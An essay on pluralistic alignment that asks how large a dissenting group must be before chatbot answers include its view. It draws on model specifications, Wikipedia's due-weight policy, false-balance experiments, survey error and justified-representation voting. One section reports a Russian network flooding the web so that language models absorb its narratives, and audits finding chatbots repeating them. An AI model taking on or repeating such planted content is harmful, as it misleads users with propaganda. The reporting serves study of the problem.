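# How Large a Dissenting Group Must Be Before AI Outputs Should Reflect It

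## What it means for an AI output to reflect a minority view

Pluralistic alignment is the area of AI research on building one system for people who disagree. A chatbot such as ChatGPT answers the same contested questions for hundreds of millions of people, and each answer has room for only some opinions. Any consistent way of sorting opinions by support implies an inclusion threshold, the smallest group share at which a view must appear. A group share is the fraction of a stated population that holds the view. Developers rarely state this threshold, though it affects the answers users get.

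OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, uses whether euthanasia should be legal as an example of a moral question. Suppose six people ask a chatbot this question. One thinks any competent adult should be able to ask for euthanasia, and another would limit it to the terminally ill. A doctor accepts switching off a ventilator but not giving a lethal injection. A religious believer holds that nobody may end a human life. A wheelchair user supports choice in principle but expects that disabled people will come under pressure to die. The sixth person wants the law to leave the matter to families.

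The chatbot might answer in three sentences that supporters stress autonomy, opponents stress the sanctity of life, and laws differ between countries. That answer has room for only two viewpoints, and it leaves out those of the doctor, the wheelchair user and the sixth person. A longer answer could include them, but people can hold more distinct views than any answer has room for, and then at least one is left out. The chatbot could avoid excluding anyone by saying only that "opinions on this vary widely", but that wouldn't reflect anyone's view.

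### Four ways to reflect a group

The most familiar way for an AI output to reflect a minority view is to mention it within a single answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used the term Overton pluralism for the complete version, in which one answer sets out all the reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Size works here as a cutoff, though not always a fixed one. If an answer has room for three views and includes those of the three largest groups, a group of 10 per cent is left out when opinion splits 45, 30, 15 and 10 per cent, but a group of 3 per cent is included when it splits 90, 5, 3 and 2. The size a group needs depends on how everyone else divides, unless the rule ties it to the number of views the answer has room for, as the voting axiom called justified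 representation does.

Asking a model the same question many times also shows what share of its answers take a given view. Under distributional pluralism, as Sorensen and colleagues define it, the model is as likely to give a particular answer as the reference population is. This standard has no minimum group size, so a view held by 1 per cent of the population appears in about one answer in a hundred. But most people ask only once, and about 99 in 100 of them will not see that view. A reader would need about 30 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a view at least once if 10 per cent of the population holds it, about 300 if 1 per cent does, and about 3,000 if 0.1 per cent does.

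The same paper identifies two more drawbacks of proportional output. Such output reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. It also requires someone to choose which population to represent, which is an open problem for a general system like ChatGPT because a view that few people hold worldwide may be the majority view in one country.

A third way is to answer faithfully from a given viewpoint when a user asks for it, which Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism. This depends on whether the model has learned enough about the view to state it as its holders would, and whether the developer permits the request. The group's share of the population hardly matters. The wheelchair user can have her argument written out in full, even if only one person in ten thousand shares it. The weakness is that a user has to ask, and the other five people in the example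 will not request an argument they have never heard of. Sorensen and colleagues add that a developer must still decide which perspectives are acceptable targets, which can be as arbitrary as deciding which answers are reasonable. They also warn that broad labels hide the differences among the people they describe. A model asked to answer as a Christian would, for example, gives a single view, though Christians hold many.

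In other cases, the system settles on one default or takes one action for everybody. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, orders a single dish for a hundred people, four of whom do not eat pork. If the agent follows a majority that wants pork, those four would need 47 allies to change the order. If it looks for a dish that nobody refuses, one person is enough. The number of dissenters needed therefore ranges from one to more than half the group, depending on the decision rule. A sensible rule would also consider how much the other 96 give up by going without pork. None of the three kinds of pluralism quite covers this case, because Sorensen and colleagues defined them for answers to queries, where the system can always give a second, different answer.

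### How an answer comes to count as "reasonable"

Under Overton pluralism, an answer must include every reasonable view and may leave out the rest, so its content depends on what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues consider a view reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" share it. They also allow additional top-down restrictions, such as those for safety.

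Because of the "or" in the definition, a view can qualify by either evidence or numbers. A view with some evidence behind it qualifies however few people hold it, so the view of a lone researcher with a promising result can count. Moral and religious views will mostly have to qualify by numbers, because it is hard to say what suggestive evidence for the sanctity of life would look like. The definition therefore sets a higher bar for a small religious group than for a small scientific one. Read literally, it also admits a factual error that enough people believe, unless a restriction from above excludes it.

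The same definitions include a second group size. An answer counts as correct, rather than merely reasonable, if someone can conclusively verify it or if the "overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds" would agree with it. The paper gives no figure for an overwhelming majority or for a significant swath, and the two standards can conflict. If 90 per cent were an overwhelming majority and 5 per cent a significant swath, then on a question that divides people 92 to 8, the majority's answer would be correct and the minority's would still be reasonable. The definitions don't settle whether an AI output should include the minority's answer.

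The authors come closest to giving a number when they describe how to build such a system. A developer could survey a population, group similar answers into clusters, and then poll people about which clusters are reasonable, "defining a minimum threshold of support". They don't say what that threshold should be. They also change what is being measured, perhaps without meaning to. The definition depends on how many people agree with a view, but the poll would measure how many consider it reasonable. Plenty of people who reject pacifism think it reasonable, so pacifists would do much better in the poll than in a headcount, while a group that its neighbours despise would do worse. The result also depends on the clustering, because if the software puts the wheelchair user's objection in the same cluster as the believer's, her group won't be counted separately.

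### Inclusion and weight

Whether an AI output includes a view is separate from the view's weight, meaning how much space or influence it gets. People who argue about "balance" often confuse the two. For example, a climate sceptic may complain that an answer excluded the sceptical view when it gave that view half a sentence, while another critic may complain that half a sentence was too much.

In long answers, a developer can set inclusion and weight independently, but in short answers each constrains the other. Suppose it takes at least 15 words to state a view so that its holders would recognise it, which is 7.5 per cent of a 200-word answer. Any group smaller than 7.5 per cent then gets either nothing or more than its proportional share. A 1 per cent group, for example, would be due only two words. Including small groups in short answers therefore means over-representing them to some extent.

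The usual objection to including a minority view is false balance, presenting a marginal view as if it had support comparable to the main one. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this danger for Overton pluralism. They suggest that an answer could state the level of support or certainty for each view, though they noted in 2024 that language models were bad at this. This is a good remedy in principle because a few words ("a small minority holds that...") correct the impression created by the space a view receives. It does require at least a rough estimate of the minority's share.

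OpenAI's 2025 Spec has separate instructions for which views to include and how much weight to give them. The model should describe "significant views" and divide its attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Wikipedia's editors work with a comparable rule on due weight. The Spec gives no guidance on how to combine acceptance and evidence when they differ, as they can for a folk remedy with millions of believers and no good trials supporting it.

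### Dissent about values and dissent about facts

That problem is easier to handle once we know what a group dissents from. OpenAI's 2025 Spec treats "Is the Earth flat?" as a factual question, on which the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On euthanasia, the model should give context, including laws, social norms and the views of different cultures, and generally take no side. On fundamental human rights violations, such as whether slavery should be legal or genocide is justified, it should clearly state that these are wrong, and the size of the dissenting group would not change that answer.

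The argument for distinguishing facts from values is that the number of people who hold a view matters differently for each. If a tenth of a country believed the Earth was flat, a poll showing this would not help a reader who wants to know the Earth's shape, though it may interest one who wants to know that the belief exists. No measurement can settle the dispute over euthanasia, and a law will bind everyone, so the number of people who object is at least relevant to how an AI describes the dispute. Some philosophers would reject even this, because if there are moral truths, popularity is no better a guide to them than it is to astronomy. But a developer who accepts that argument still has to decide whose moral judgement the model should follow, and most would rather not make that choice.

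Real disputes mix disagreements about values with disagreements about facts. The believer's objection to euthanasia is about values, while the wheelchair user's is largely a prediction that legal euthanasia will lead to pressure on disabled people. Researchers can look for evidence of that pressure in countries where euthanasia is legal. A good answer could report her worry and the evidence for and against it, without disputing the believer's premise. Treating a whole group as factually mistaken because one of its claims is false would exclude people whose underlying values deserve a mention. It is just as easy to make the opposite error of deferring to a false claim because a group presents it as part of its identity.

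### What the current rules require

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and the eighth on 29 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's comparison of the texts, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). The company trains its models on the document and admits that they do not yet fully follow it.

In the October 2025 version, now superseded, OpenAI told the model to "fairly describe significant views, particularly those supported by reliable sources" in a section on taking an objective point of view. The section gives no figure for how widely held a view must be to count as "significant". A neighbouring section lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" among the ways a model might steer a user towards an agenda, so leaving a view out can break the rules. But a reader can't tell a selective omission from an ordinary one without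 knowing which views should have been included, and the only guide to that is again the word "significant".

The sample answers in the 2025 document are more revealing than the rule. Each presents two positions. The answer on higher taxes for the wealthy gives the case for and the case against, the one on affirmative action gives the views of proponents and critics, and the one on where to get a dog covers shelters and breeders. Someone who would keep preferences in university admissions but base them on family income fits neither side of the affirmative action answer. A model trained on examples like these might well learn to give two views per question, whatever its developers meant by "significant".

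The model has much more latitude when a user requests a particular view. In the same version, OpenAI said that it should then generally "present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", and the examples include an argument that Stalin was a good leader, with the deaths of millions stated at the outset. Developers who build products on the model may also set its viewpoint. In one example, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI admits that the end user may not know about the instruction.

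The October 2026 version reorganises the whole document around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a perspective, but the model should not infer one from what they seem to want to hear. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) describes the rule in much the same way. Unless they ask for something different, the believer and the doctor should therefore get substantially the same answer about euthanasia. There must be a reason to include the believer's view in an answer meant for everyone, and its popularity in the believer's own community is not such a reason.

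日本時事新聞 compared the August and October 2026 texts and reports no numerical test for views among the changes. It does report a disclaimer that the five values do not limit which human values the model should respect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A view that 3 per cent of people hold is a difficult case. A fixed percentage would also fit poorly with the direction OpenAI has chosen. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

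The new version applies a different kind of test to actions. According to 日本時事新聞, the model needs explicit and specific permission before it causes side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. This test depends on how badly an action affects someone, so it would protect even a single person.

OpenAI also recruited about 1,000 English-reading people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, to review how models behave on value-sensitive subjects. It changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements but not others, citing practical difficulties. The size of such a sample limits how small a group it can reliably include. Even a perfectly random sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of including no one from a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population.

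Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relies more on character than on rules, a contrast that Mowshowitz draws and thinks the new Spec has widened. Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested political and moral questions and hold back personal opinions. That reticence applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so. The constitution sets no minimum share of the population that must hold a view. The test is whether the people who disagree are reasonable and informed, so a thoughtful community of a few hundred could pass while a large but badly misinformed public might not.

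The US federal rule dates from an executive order of July 2025 and requires the language models that government agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the outputs unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on contract terms and on the documentation that agencies should get from vendors. Neither text sets a minimum share of people who must hold a view before outputs should reflect it. The neutrality clause concerns intention, so a model that omitted every opinion held by less than 20 per cent of people could arguably comply, provided that nobody had designed the omission to favour a side.

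### Three test cases

Three kinds of group pose problems for any threshold, and all three could arise in the euthanasia debate. The first is a peaceful religious sect of a few thousand people that forbids its members any medical step that might shorten life. Its share of a national population is close to zero, so almost any rule based on size will exclude it. It can still appeal to freedom of religion, and its members have to live under the same law as everyone else.

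An extremist position might be that the state should kill severely disabled people whether or not they consent. Its supporters could easily outnumber the sect. A threshold based only on numbers that includes the sect's view would then have to include theirs too, so excluding the extremist view requires a criterion other than size.

Disabled people who fear pressure to die are the vulnerable group. They are few compared with the electorate, they have more at stake in the answer than most of its readers, and the extremists are talking about them.

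## What is counted: people, published sources or text

A group's share depends on the total it is measured against, and people who say "hardly anyone believes that" seldom say which total they mean. At least three counts are in use. Pollsters count the people who hold a view, and Wikipedia's editors count the published sources that support it. Training a language model amounts to counting text, because the model learns from how often and in what ways people have written about a subject. A view can be common by one count and negligible by another, so a threshold of 5 per cent means little until it is defined as a share of people, published sources or text.

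### Counting people

Some Jains, followers of an ancient Indian religion centred on non-violence, fast to death when they are very old or terminally ill. They call the fast santhara and regard it as a religious discipline rather than suicide. In August 2015 the High Court of the Indian state of Rajasthan ruled that the practice was a crime, but India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling later that month. A chatbot's answer about assisted dying could mention the Jain view or leave it out.

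India's 2011 census counted about 4.5 million Jains. They made up roughly 0.06 per cent of the world's population, 0.4 per cent of India's and 0.9 per cent of Rajasthan's. If Jains were twice as likely as other Indians to use a chatbot, they would be about 0.7 per cent of its Indian users. A ban on the fast would stop almost nobody except Jains, so they are close to 100 per cent of the people it would directly affect. The largest of these figures is more than 1,500 times the smallest, so the choice of population matters much more than whether the threshold is 1 per cent or 5 per cent.

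Counting the whole world's population treats all users alike, but it gives small nations very little weight. A view held by every person in Estonia would have a share below 0.02 per cent. A country is a natural choice for questions that its law will settle, but many moral and religious questions don't belong to any one country. Developers know most about their own users, who are also the people reading the answers. But a count of users would miss people who gave up on a chatbot because it ignored their views, which would make leaving those views out seem justified.

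Counting the people affected has the strongest moral appeal, but it is also the easiest method to manipulate. Supporters of a ban on santhara might say that it protects old people whose families would push them to fast, while opponents might say that it affects only believers who have chosen freely. Anyone who lists the affected people has therefore already taken a position on that dispute. For a question about what the law should be, the best default is probably to count the people the law binds and to mention separately any group that bears much more of the burden.

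The numerator can also be wrong. The census counted Jains, not people who approve of santhara. Some Jains may disapprove of it, and some people of other faiths or none defend it as a personal liberty. Membership is often used as a proxy for opinion because it is easier to count.

### Counting published sources

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires articles to cover "all the significant views that have been published by reliable sources". Under the principle of due weight, editors give each view space in proportion to its prominence in those sources, not its prevalence among the general public or Wikipedia's editors. Articles should generally omit the views of tiny minorities, which is why the article on the Earth does not directly mention modern belief in a flat Earth.

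Wikipedia's policy uses a three-part test rather than a percentage. Co-founder Jimmy Wales posted the test to a mailing list in September 2003. If a majority holds a view, an editor should easily find support for it in commonly accepted reference texts. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should easily be able to name prominent adherents. A view held by an extremely small minority does not belong in Wikipedia, "regardless of whether it is true", except perhaps in an ancillary article.

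Wales's test is easy to apply because it requires looking up a view's prominent adherents, not counting all of them. A theory shared by twenty professors can pass, while a folk belief with twenty million adherents may fail if none of them is prominent. In the euthanasia example, the religious believer passes because popes have written on the subject, and the wheelchair user passes because well-known disability campaigners make her argument. The sect of a few thousand fails unless it has a famous member.

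A minority view left out of the main article can still have its own article, which may give as much detail as the sources support, provided it also explains the majority view. A chatbot can similarly cover a particular view when a user asks about it by name, but its default answer has no separate place for the views it leaves out.

Source counts also need a denominator, and proponents of a fringe theory can choose one that makes it look widely accepted. Homeopathy could have the support of every homeopathy journal and still have very little support across medicine. CAPipedia's fringe theories guideline, copied from Wikipedia's, prevents this by measuring prominence against the entire field. It calls counts limited to a subset of specialists or to the theory's proponents biased and unrepresentative. The guideline also separates acceptance from notability. Few people may believe that the Moon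 landings were fake, but the idea gets its own article because books, television programmes and NASA have discussed it so much.

Counting sources suits factual disputes because people who publish on them have usually examined the evidence, and reviewers have checked some of their work. The count can also change as the evidence does. Geologists rejected continental drift for decades because nobody could explain what moved the continents, and they accepted it once plate tectonics supplied a mechanism. Until then, a source count would have shown drift to be a minority view. Under the guideline, this delay is acceptable, and Wikipedia should not try to predict which theories will be accepted. Drift could have qualified sooner as a reasonable view under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, because there was suggestive evidence for it.

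The method also takes a lot of work. In Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia for 25 years, defends due weight. In her experience, the policy makes editors look for better sources when they disagree, and the article improves. But she says less popular articles don't consistently get this attention, and she finds "glaring gaps" in many of those she edits.

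The case for counting published sources is weaker on questions of value. A professor of medicine knows more than a bus driver about how morphine works, but it isn't obvious that the professor's opinion on whether people may choose to die should count for more. People who publish also differ from people who don't in education, income and religion. Many disputes involve both facts and values, so they need both counts. In one poll of leading American economists, 93 per cent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy standards for cars. Whether to have such a tax is a separate question. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a question of value, for which it measures balance by asking the public.

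### How false balance misleads readers

Wikipedia's rule against equal treatment for marginal views rests on a prediction about readers, and psychologists have tested it. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, used the economists' poll. Each of 393 Americans saw one of four statements, along with the exact percentages of economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. On the carbon tax, 93% agreed, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. On whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled people to find work, the figures were 38%, 27% and 36%. In half of the conditions, participants also read one short comment from an economist on each side and were told how the comments had been chosen.

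Participants who read the two comments saw less difference between the issues on which economists agreed and those on which they were divided, mostly because the comments made agreement look weaker on the high-agreement issues. These participants were also less inclined to think economists agreed enough on those issues to guide government policy. The effect was modest, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in perceived agreement not explained by other factors, but it occurred even though everyone had the correct numbers on the same screen. *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016), Koehler's University of Waterloo summary for general readers, suggests that people may picture one person on each side, or may struggle to discount a plausible argument even when they know how few experts accept it.

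This is a difficulty for Sorensen and colleagues' proposal that AI answers state how much support each view has. Stating the level of support still does a lot of good, though. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, asked 714 Americans what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The usual figure is about 97 per cent. The average guess was 68.9 per cent in a control group, 63.5 per cent among people who had read a news article giving contrarian scientists equal voice, and 86.1 per cent among people who had seen the 97 per cent figure before reading that article. The article did not significantly change people's acceptance of climate change itself.

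Across the two experiments, readers told the level of agreement do far better than readers told nothing, but somewhat worse if they also see a matched pair of opposing comments. So an answer that quotes a dissenting economist and adds "only 2 per cent agree" will still lead some readers to overestimate the dissent.

Giving the majority more space may not solve this either. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three experiments in which a total of 887 people watched a mock television debate about vaccinating against an invented disease. Some versions had three advocates of vaccination and three deniers, and others had five advocates and one denier. The five-to-one panel did not detectably protect viewers from the denier's arguments, even in the experiment where all the guests spoke. A short warning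 about false balance before the debate did help. The participants were mostly students, and none of the experiments used a chatbot, but the results suggest that giving the majority view more words is a poor substitute for telling readers plainly where the experts stand.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) examined whether language models produce false balance without being told to. It collected 135,000 responses from three small open models to questions on climate change, vaccines and evolution, asked by users who sounded neutral, worried or sceptical. User scepticism did not push any of the models towards false balance on climate change. Responses from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B asserted the scientific consensus on climate almost three times as often when users were strongly sceptical as when they were neutral. But the same model's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when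 the user was sceptical. These models are far smaller than the leading chatbots, so the results are weak evidence about what most people now see.

### Sanger's objection

Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger thinks that due weight has ruined the site's neutrality. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he argues that how Wikipedia defines "significant" and "reliable" determines the outcome before anyone counts anything. People with different worldviews trust different sources, so an encyclopedia that first declares some sources unreliable will be biased however carefully it counts the rest. In his view, Wikipedia's choices favour a globalist, academic, secular and progressive outlook. He cites, among other examples, the article on Yahweh, which describes the God of the Bible as an ancient Semitic deity of weather and war. Sanger says that many religious scholars of the Bible disagree and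 that the article ignores them.

Sanger would replace due weight with roughly equal space for competing views, and he would not entirely remove even extreme minority positions. Where there are many competing opinions, he would sometimes divide the space according to the share of affected people who hold each one, or the share of academics if the dispute is academic. He calls this an imperfect solution and concedes that no encyclopedia can represent every view, because "there are many cranks in the world". He therefore needs a threshold too, but he doesn't say where it should be.

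Sanger is wrong to say that calling a balance "false" declares one side right. Koehler asked readers how far the experts agreed, and that question has a correct answer whichever experts are right. Sanger also recommends labelling a view as that of a small minority while giving it equal space, which is close to the arrangement that misled Koehler's readers.

The objection to the choice of sources is harder to answer. Sanger notes that what a majority of sources looks like "depends on what the reference group is". Historians and archaeologists are a sensible reference group for the date of a biblical text. But choosing secular academics rather than theologians largely determines the result when the question is whether God exists, and counting sources provides no neutral way to choose between the two groups. An AI developer that used Wikipedia's rule for religious or moral questions would have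 the same problem.

In June 2026 Wikipedia banned Sanger indefinitely. He says it was for promoting an initiative against bias towards "currently disfavoured views and groups" (Bandler, 2026, *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*). Editors said that he had recruited supporters from outside the site, which he denies. Wikipedia forbids such recruiting because selective invitations can rig a discussion, according to Techdirt. The reliability of a count of sources depends on the process that decides which sources to admit, and campaigners can pack that process much as they can pack a poll.

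### Counting text

A language model first learns to predict a large body of text, much of it from the web. The amount of that text supporting a view reflects how much people have written in its favor rather than how many people hold it. A person who has posted ten thousand comments about vaccines contributes ten thousand times, while a person who has never posted contributes nothing.

The distortion is easy to calculate. Suppose a group makes up a share p of the population and its members each write r times as much about a subject as other people do. Its share of the text is then

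pr / (pr + 1 − p).

A group that is 1 per cent of the population and whose members each write 50 times as much as everyone else produces about 34 per cent of the text. A group that is 10 per cent of the population and whose members each write a tenth as much as others produces about 1 per cent. With a threshold of 5 per cent, counting text would include the first group and exclude the second, while counting people would do the reverse.

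Heavy coverage can also come from opponents. Most of what people write about the flat Earth may well be mockery or rebuttal, so a model's training data can include a great deal of text about a view that almost nobody defends. The share of text about a view is therefore a poor guide to how many people believe it. That share also doesn't carry over directly into a model's answers, because developers filter and deduplicate their data, and later stages of training change how the model uses it.

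Deliberate flooding can also inflate counts of published text. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that a Russian network called Pravda was saturating the web with Kremlin narratives so that language models would use them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. That figure does not show how many people hold the network's views. *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence* (Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka, 2026) reports that NewsGuard then tested ten chatbots, which repeated the network's false narratives 33 per cent of the time. The models in that audit, such as GPT-4o, are now well out of date.

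In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. InternetUA reports that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31 per cent used them without mentioning their source, and 52 per cent rebutted them.

Chatbots that search the web can pick up such material when a user asks a question, even if it had no effect on their training. On an obscure subject, this takes very little text. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, examined topics that mainstream outlets had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. The topics were chosen because they lacked coverage,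 so the figure does not describe ordinary use. On such topics, one campaign can account for all the available text, for example if only four websites discuss an invented scandal and all four belong to the campaign.

The language of a question also affects which sources are counted. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6 per cent of the time, against 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. People who ask about the same election in different languages could therefore get answers drawn from very different sources, even though the electorate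 is the same.

### What a survey can miss

Counting people avoids these distortions but requires a survey, and surveys often miss small groups. If a group makes up a share p of the population and a survey questions n people at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is (1 − p)ⁿ. By this formula, a random sample the size of OpenAI's panel of reviewers would have a 37 per cent chance of missing a group that includes one in a thousand people.

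If a group makes up a share p of the population, a random sample of n people has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of missing it entirely. To have a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one member, a pollster needs that figure to be no more than 0.05. When p is small, this takes a sample of about 3/p people, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| Group share | Chance that a survey of 1,000 reaches no member | Respondents needed for a 95% chance of reaching one |
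|---|---|---|
| 1% | less than 0.01% | about 300 |
| 0.3% | 5% | about 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | about 30,000 |

Finding one member of a group shows little more than that the group exists. Estimating the size of a group that makes up 0.1 per cent of the population to within a quarter of its true value, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 61,000 respondents. Even if the group makes up 1 per cent, a random survey of 1,000 people will usually include only about four to sixteen of its members, which is too few to tell whether they agree with one another.

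Any cutoff makes such errors matter more. If a group's true share is exactly 5 per cent and the threshold is also 5 per cent, the group has about an even chance of passing in a single poll. A group of 4 per cent will pass in about one in fifteen polls of 1,000 people. A developer could use larger samples, average several polls, or count a group as passing if its margin of error includes the threshold. The last option favours inclusion, especially when the survey is small.

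### Insincere answers

These formulas assume that everyone answers honestly. That assumption can fail in opt-in polls, whose respondents volunteer online, often for small payments. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, estimated that 4 to 7 per cent of respondents in such polls gave bogus answers, compared with about 1 per cent in panels recruited through random samples of home addresses.

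A second Pew report, *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young adults and Hispanic adults* (2024), describes an opt-in survey in which 12 per cent of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true figure rounds to zero. The report also discusses an opt-in poll from December 2023 in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a panel recruited by address, 3 per cent of that age group agreed. With a threshold of 5 or 10 per cent, Holocaust denial would have counted as the view of a substantial minority of young people based on the first poll, but not based on Pew's panel.

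Bogus answers distort estimates most for the smallest groups. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of people really hold a view, and that 5 per cent of respondents click without reading and say yes half the time. The survey will report a share of about 2.6 per cent, and 96 per cent of the apparent believers will be careless or joking. Even if only 1 per cent of respondents answer this way, the reported share will be 0.6 per cent, and about five in six apparent believers will not be real. A larger sample does not help, because the number of bogus answers grows in proportion to it.

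Researchers can screen people out with questions that test attention, but this may exclude a large share of the sample. In Cook and colleagues' climate experiment, 341 of the 1,092 people failed the attention checks, though some had probably just skimmed an article rather than answered insincerely. Screening also can't help count people who hide an unpopular opinion or belong to a sect that stays off the internet. A reported share of 2 or 3 per cent from an opt-in poll may therefore be noise, and a share of zero doesn't prove that nobody holds the view. Organised groups can also distort the results deliberately.

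### Where one group ends and another begins

Even with a perfect survey, someone must decide which answers to group together. Suppose that 12 per cent of a population opposes legal euthanasia, split equally among four different reasons. With a threshold of 5 per cent, opponents qualify as one group, but the 3 per cent who hold each reason do not qualify separately. An answer that treats opponents as one group might say that some people object and give only the best-known reason, which three-quarters of the objectors do not share.

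How other people are grouped can matter just as much. If 60 per cent of people support a proposal, 25 per cent oppose it and 15 per cent want a compromise, an answer with room for the three largest groups includes all three. But if the software splits the supporters into clusters of 24, 20 and 16 per cent, the three largest groups are the opponents and two clusters of supporters. Nobody's opinion has changed, but the answer now leaves out the people who want a compromise.

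For each of 20 contested American issues, Stray and colleagues picked one standard survey question and divided people by their answers. On abortion, one side thinks it should be legal in all or most cases and the other thinks it should be illegal in all or most. Somebody who would allow abortion only after rape is therefore on the same side as somebody who would never allow it. Two sides are easy to measure, but the method cannot detect a minority within either.

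The researchers had good reason to define the sides separately for each issue. Among their 7,434 participants, the main divide was between liberals and conservatives, but opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to that divide. Counting conservatives would therefore give a poor estimate of how many people support the death penalty. The researchers suggest that future work could use software to find a small set of positions that represents a population proportionally, instead of assuming the sides in advance. Someone would still have to choose how many positions to look for.

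Developers could limit this freedom by writing the sentence that might appear in an answer and then counting the people who accept it, much as the axiom of justified representation requires a group to share at least one statement. For example, many people who can walk would accept the sentence "legal euthanasia will put disabled people under pressure to die", so the wheelchair user's group could be many times larger than the number of people who use wheelchairs.

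## Justified representation: a threshold set by the room available

A developer who has written candidate statements and counted the people who accept each one still needs a cutoff. A round number such as 5 per cent is hard to justify over 4 or 6. Voting theorists have found a way to derive the cutoff from the number of viewpoints an answer has room for. If it has room for five, each can stand for a fifth of the population, so a group that makes up a fifth has a fair claim to one. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) formalises this idea as justified representation (JR), an axiom that any outcome either meets or fails.

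Justified representation comes from work on committee elections in which voters may approve as many candidates as they like. The obvious rule, electing the candidates with the most approvals, can leave nearly half the voters without a candidate they approve. If 51 per cent approve the same k candidates for k seats, and the rest approve only other candidates, those k candidates win every seat. A chatbot that lists the most popular arguments on a question could leave out a large minority's arguments in the same way.

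### What the axiom requires

Suppose n people each accept some of the candidate statements, and an answer has k places. JR rules out one kind of answer. There must be no group of n/k or more people who all accept some common statement but who find nothing in the answer that any of them accepts. In symbols, let Aᵢ be the set of statements that person i accepts and W the set of k statements in the answer. Then no group G may satisfy all three of these conditions:

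- |G| ≥ n/k
- at least one statement belongs to Aᵢ for every i in G
- Aᵢ ∩ W = ∅ for every i in G

With 100 people and 5 places, a cohesive group needs at least 20 members to qualify for the guarantee. A group is cohesive if its members all accept at least one common statement. With 10 places, the threshold falls to 10 members.

JR allows an answer to include a group below the threshold. A developer can give a spare place to a group of three people because they are vulnerable, because they have a good argument, or for no reason, as long as every other group still gets any representation it is guaranteed.

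Suppose 100 people read statements about euthanasia. Five of the statements favour a broad right to it, and 51 people accept all five. The other 49 reject those five and accept one other statement each: 22 accept "nobody may end a human life", 15 accept "legal euthanasia will put disabled people under pressure to die", 8 would let doctors withdraw treatment but not give a lethal injection, and 4 would leave the matter to families. An answer made up of the five most popular statements would include only the majority's. JR rules out that answer because it leaves out the group of 22. But JR allows an answer with four of the majority's statements and "nobody may end a human life", even though the remaining 27 people accept nothing in it.

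### How to find an answer that passes

Some answer satisfies JR whatever people think, and a simple method finds one. Aziz and colleagues call it greedy approval voting:

1. Start with an empty answer and treat everyone as uncovered.
2. For each statement, count the uncovered people who accept it.
3. Add the statement with the highest count to the answer.
4. Mark everyone who accepts that statement as covered.
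5. Repeat from step 2 until the answer is full. If everyone is covered before then, fill the remaining places with anything.

In the euthanasia example, the method first picks one of the majority's statements, which covers 51 people. It then picks the statements of the groups of 22, 15, 8 and 4, in that order, so that everyone has a statement they accept.

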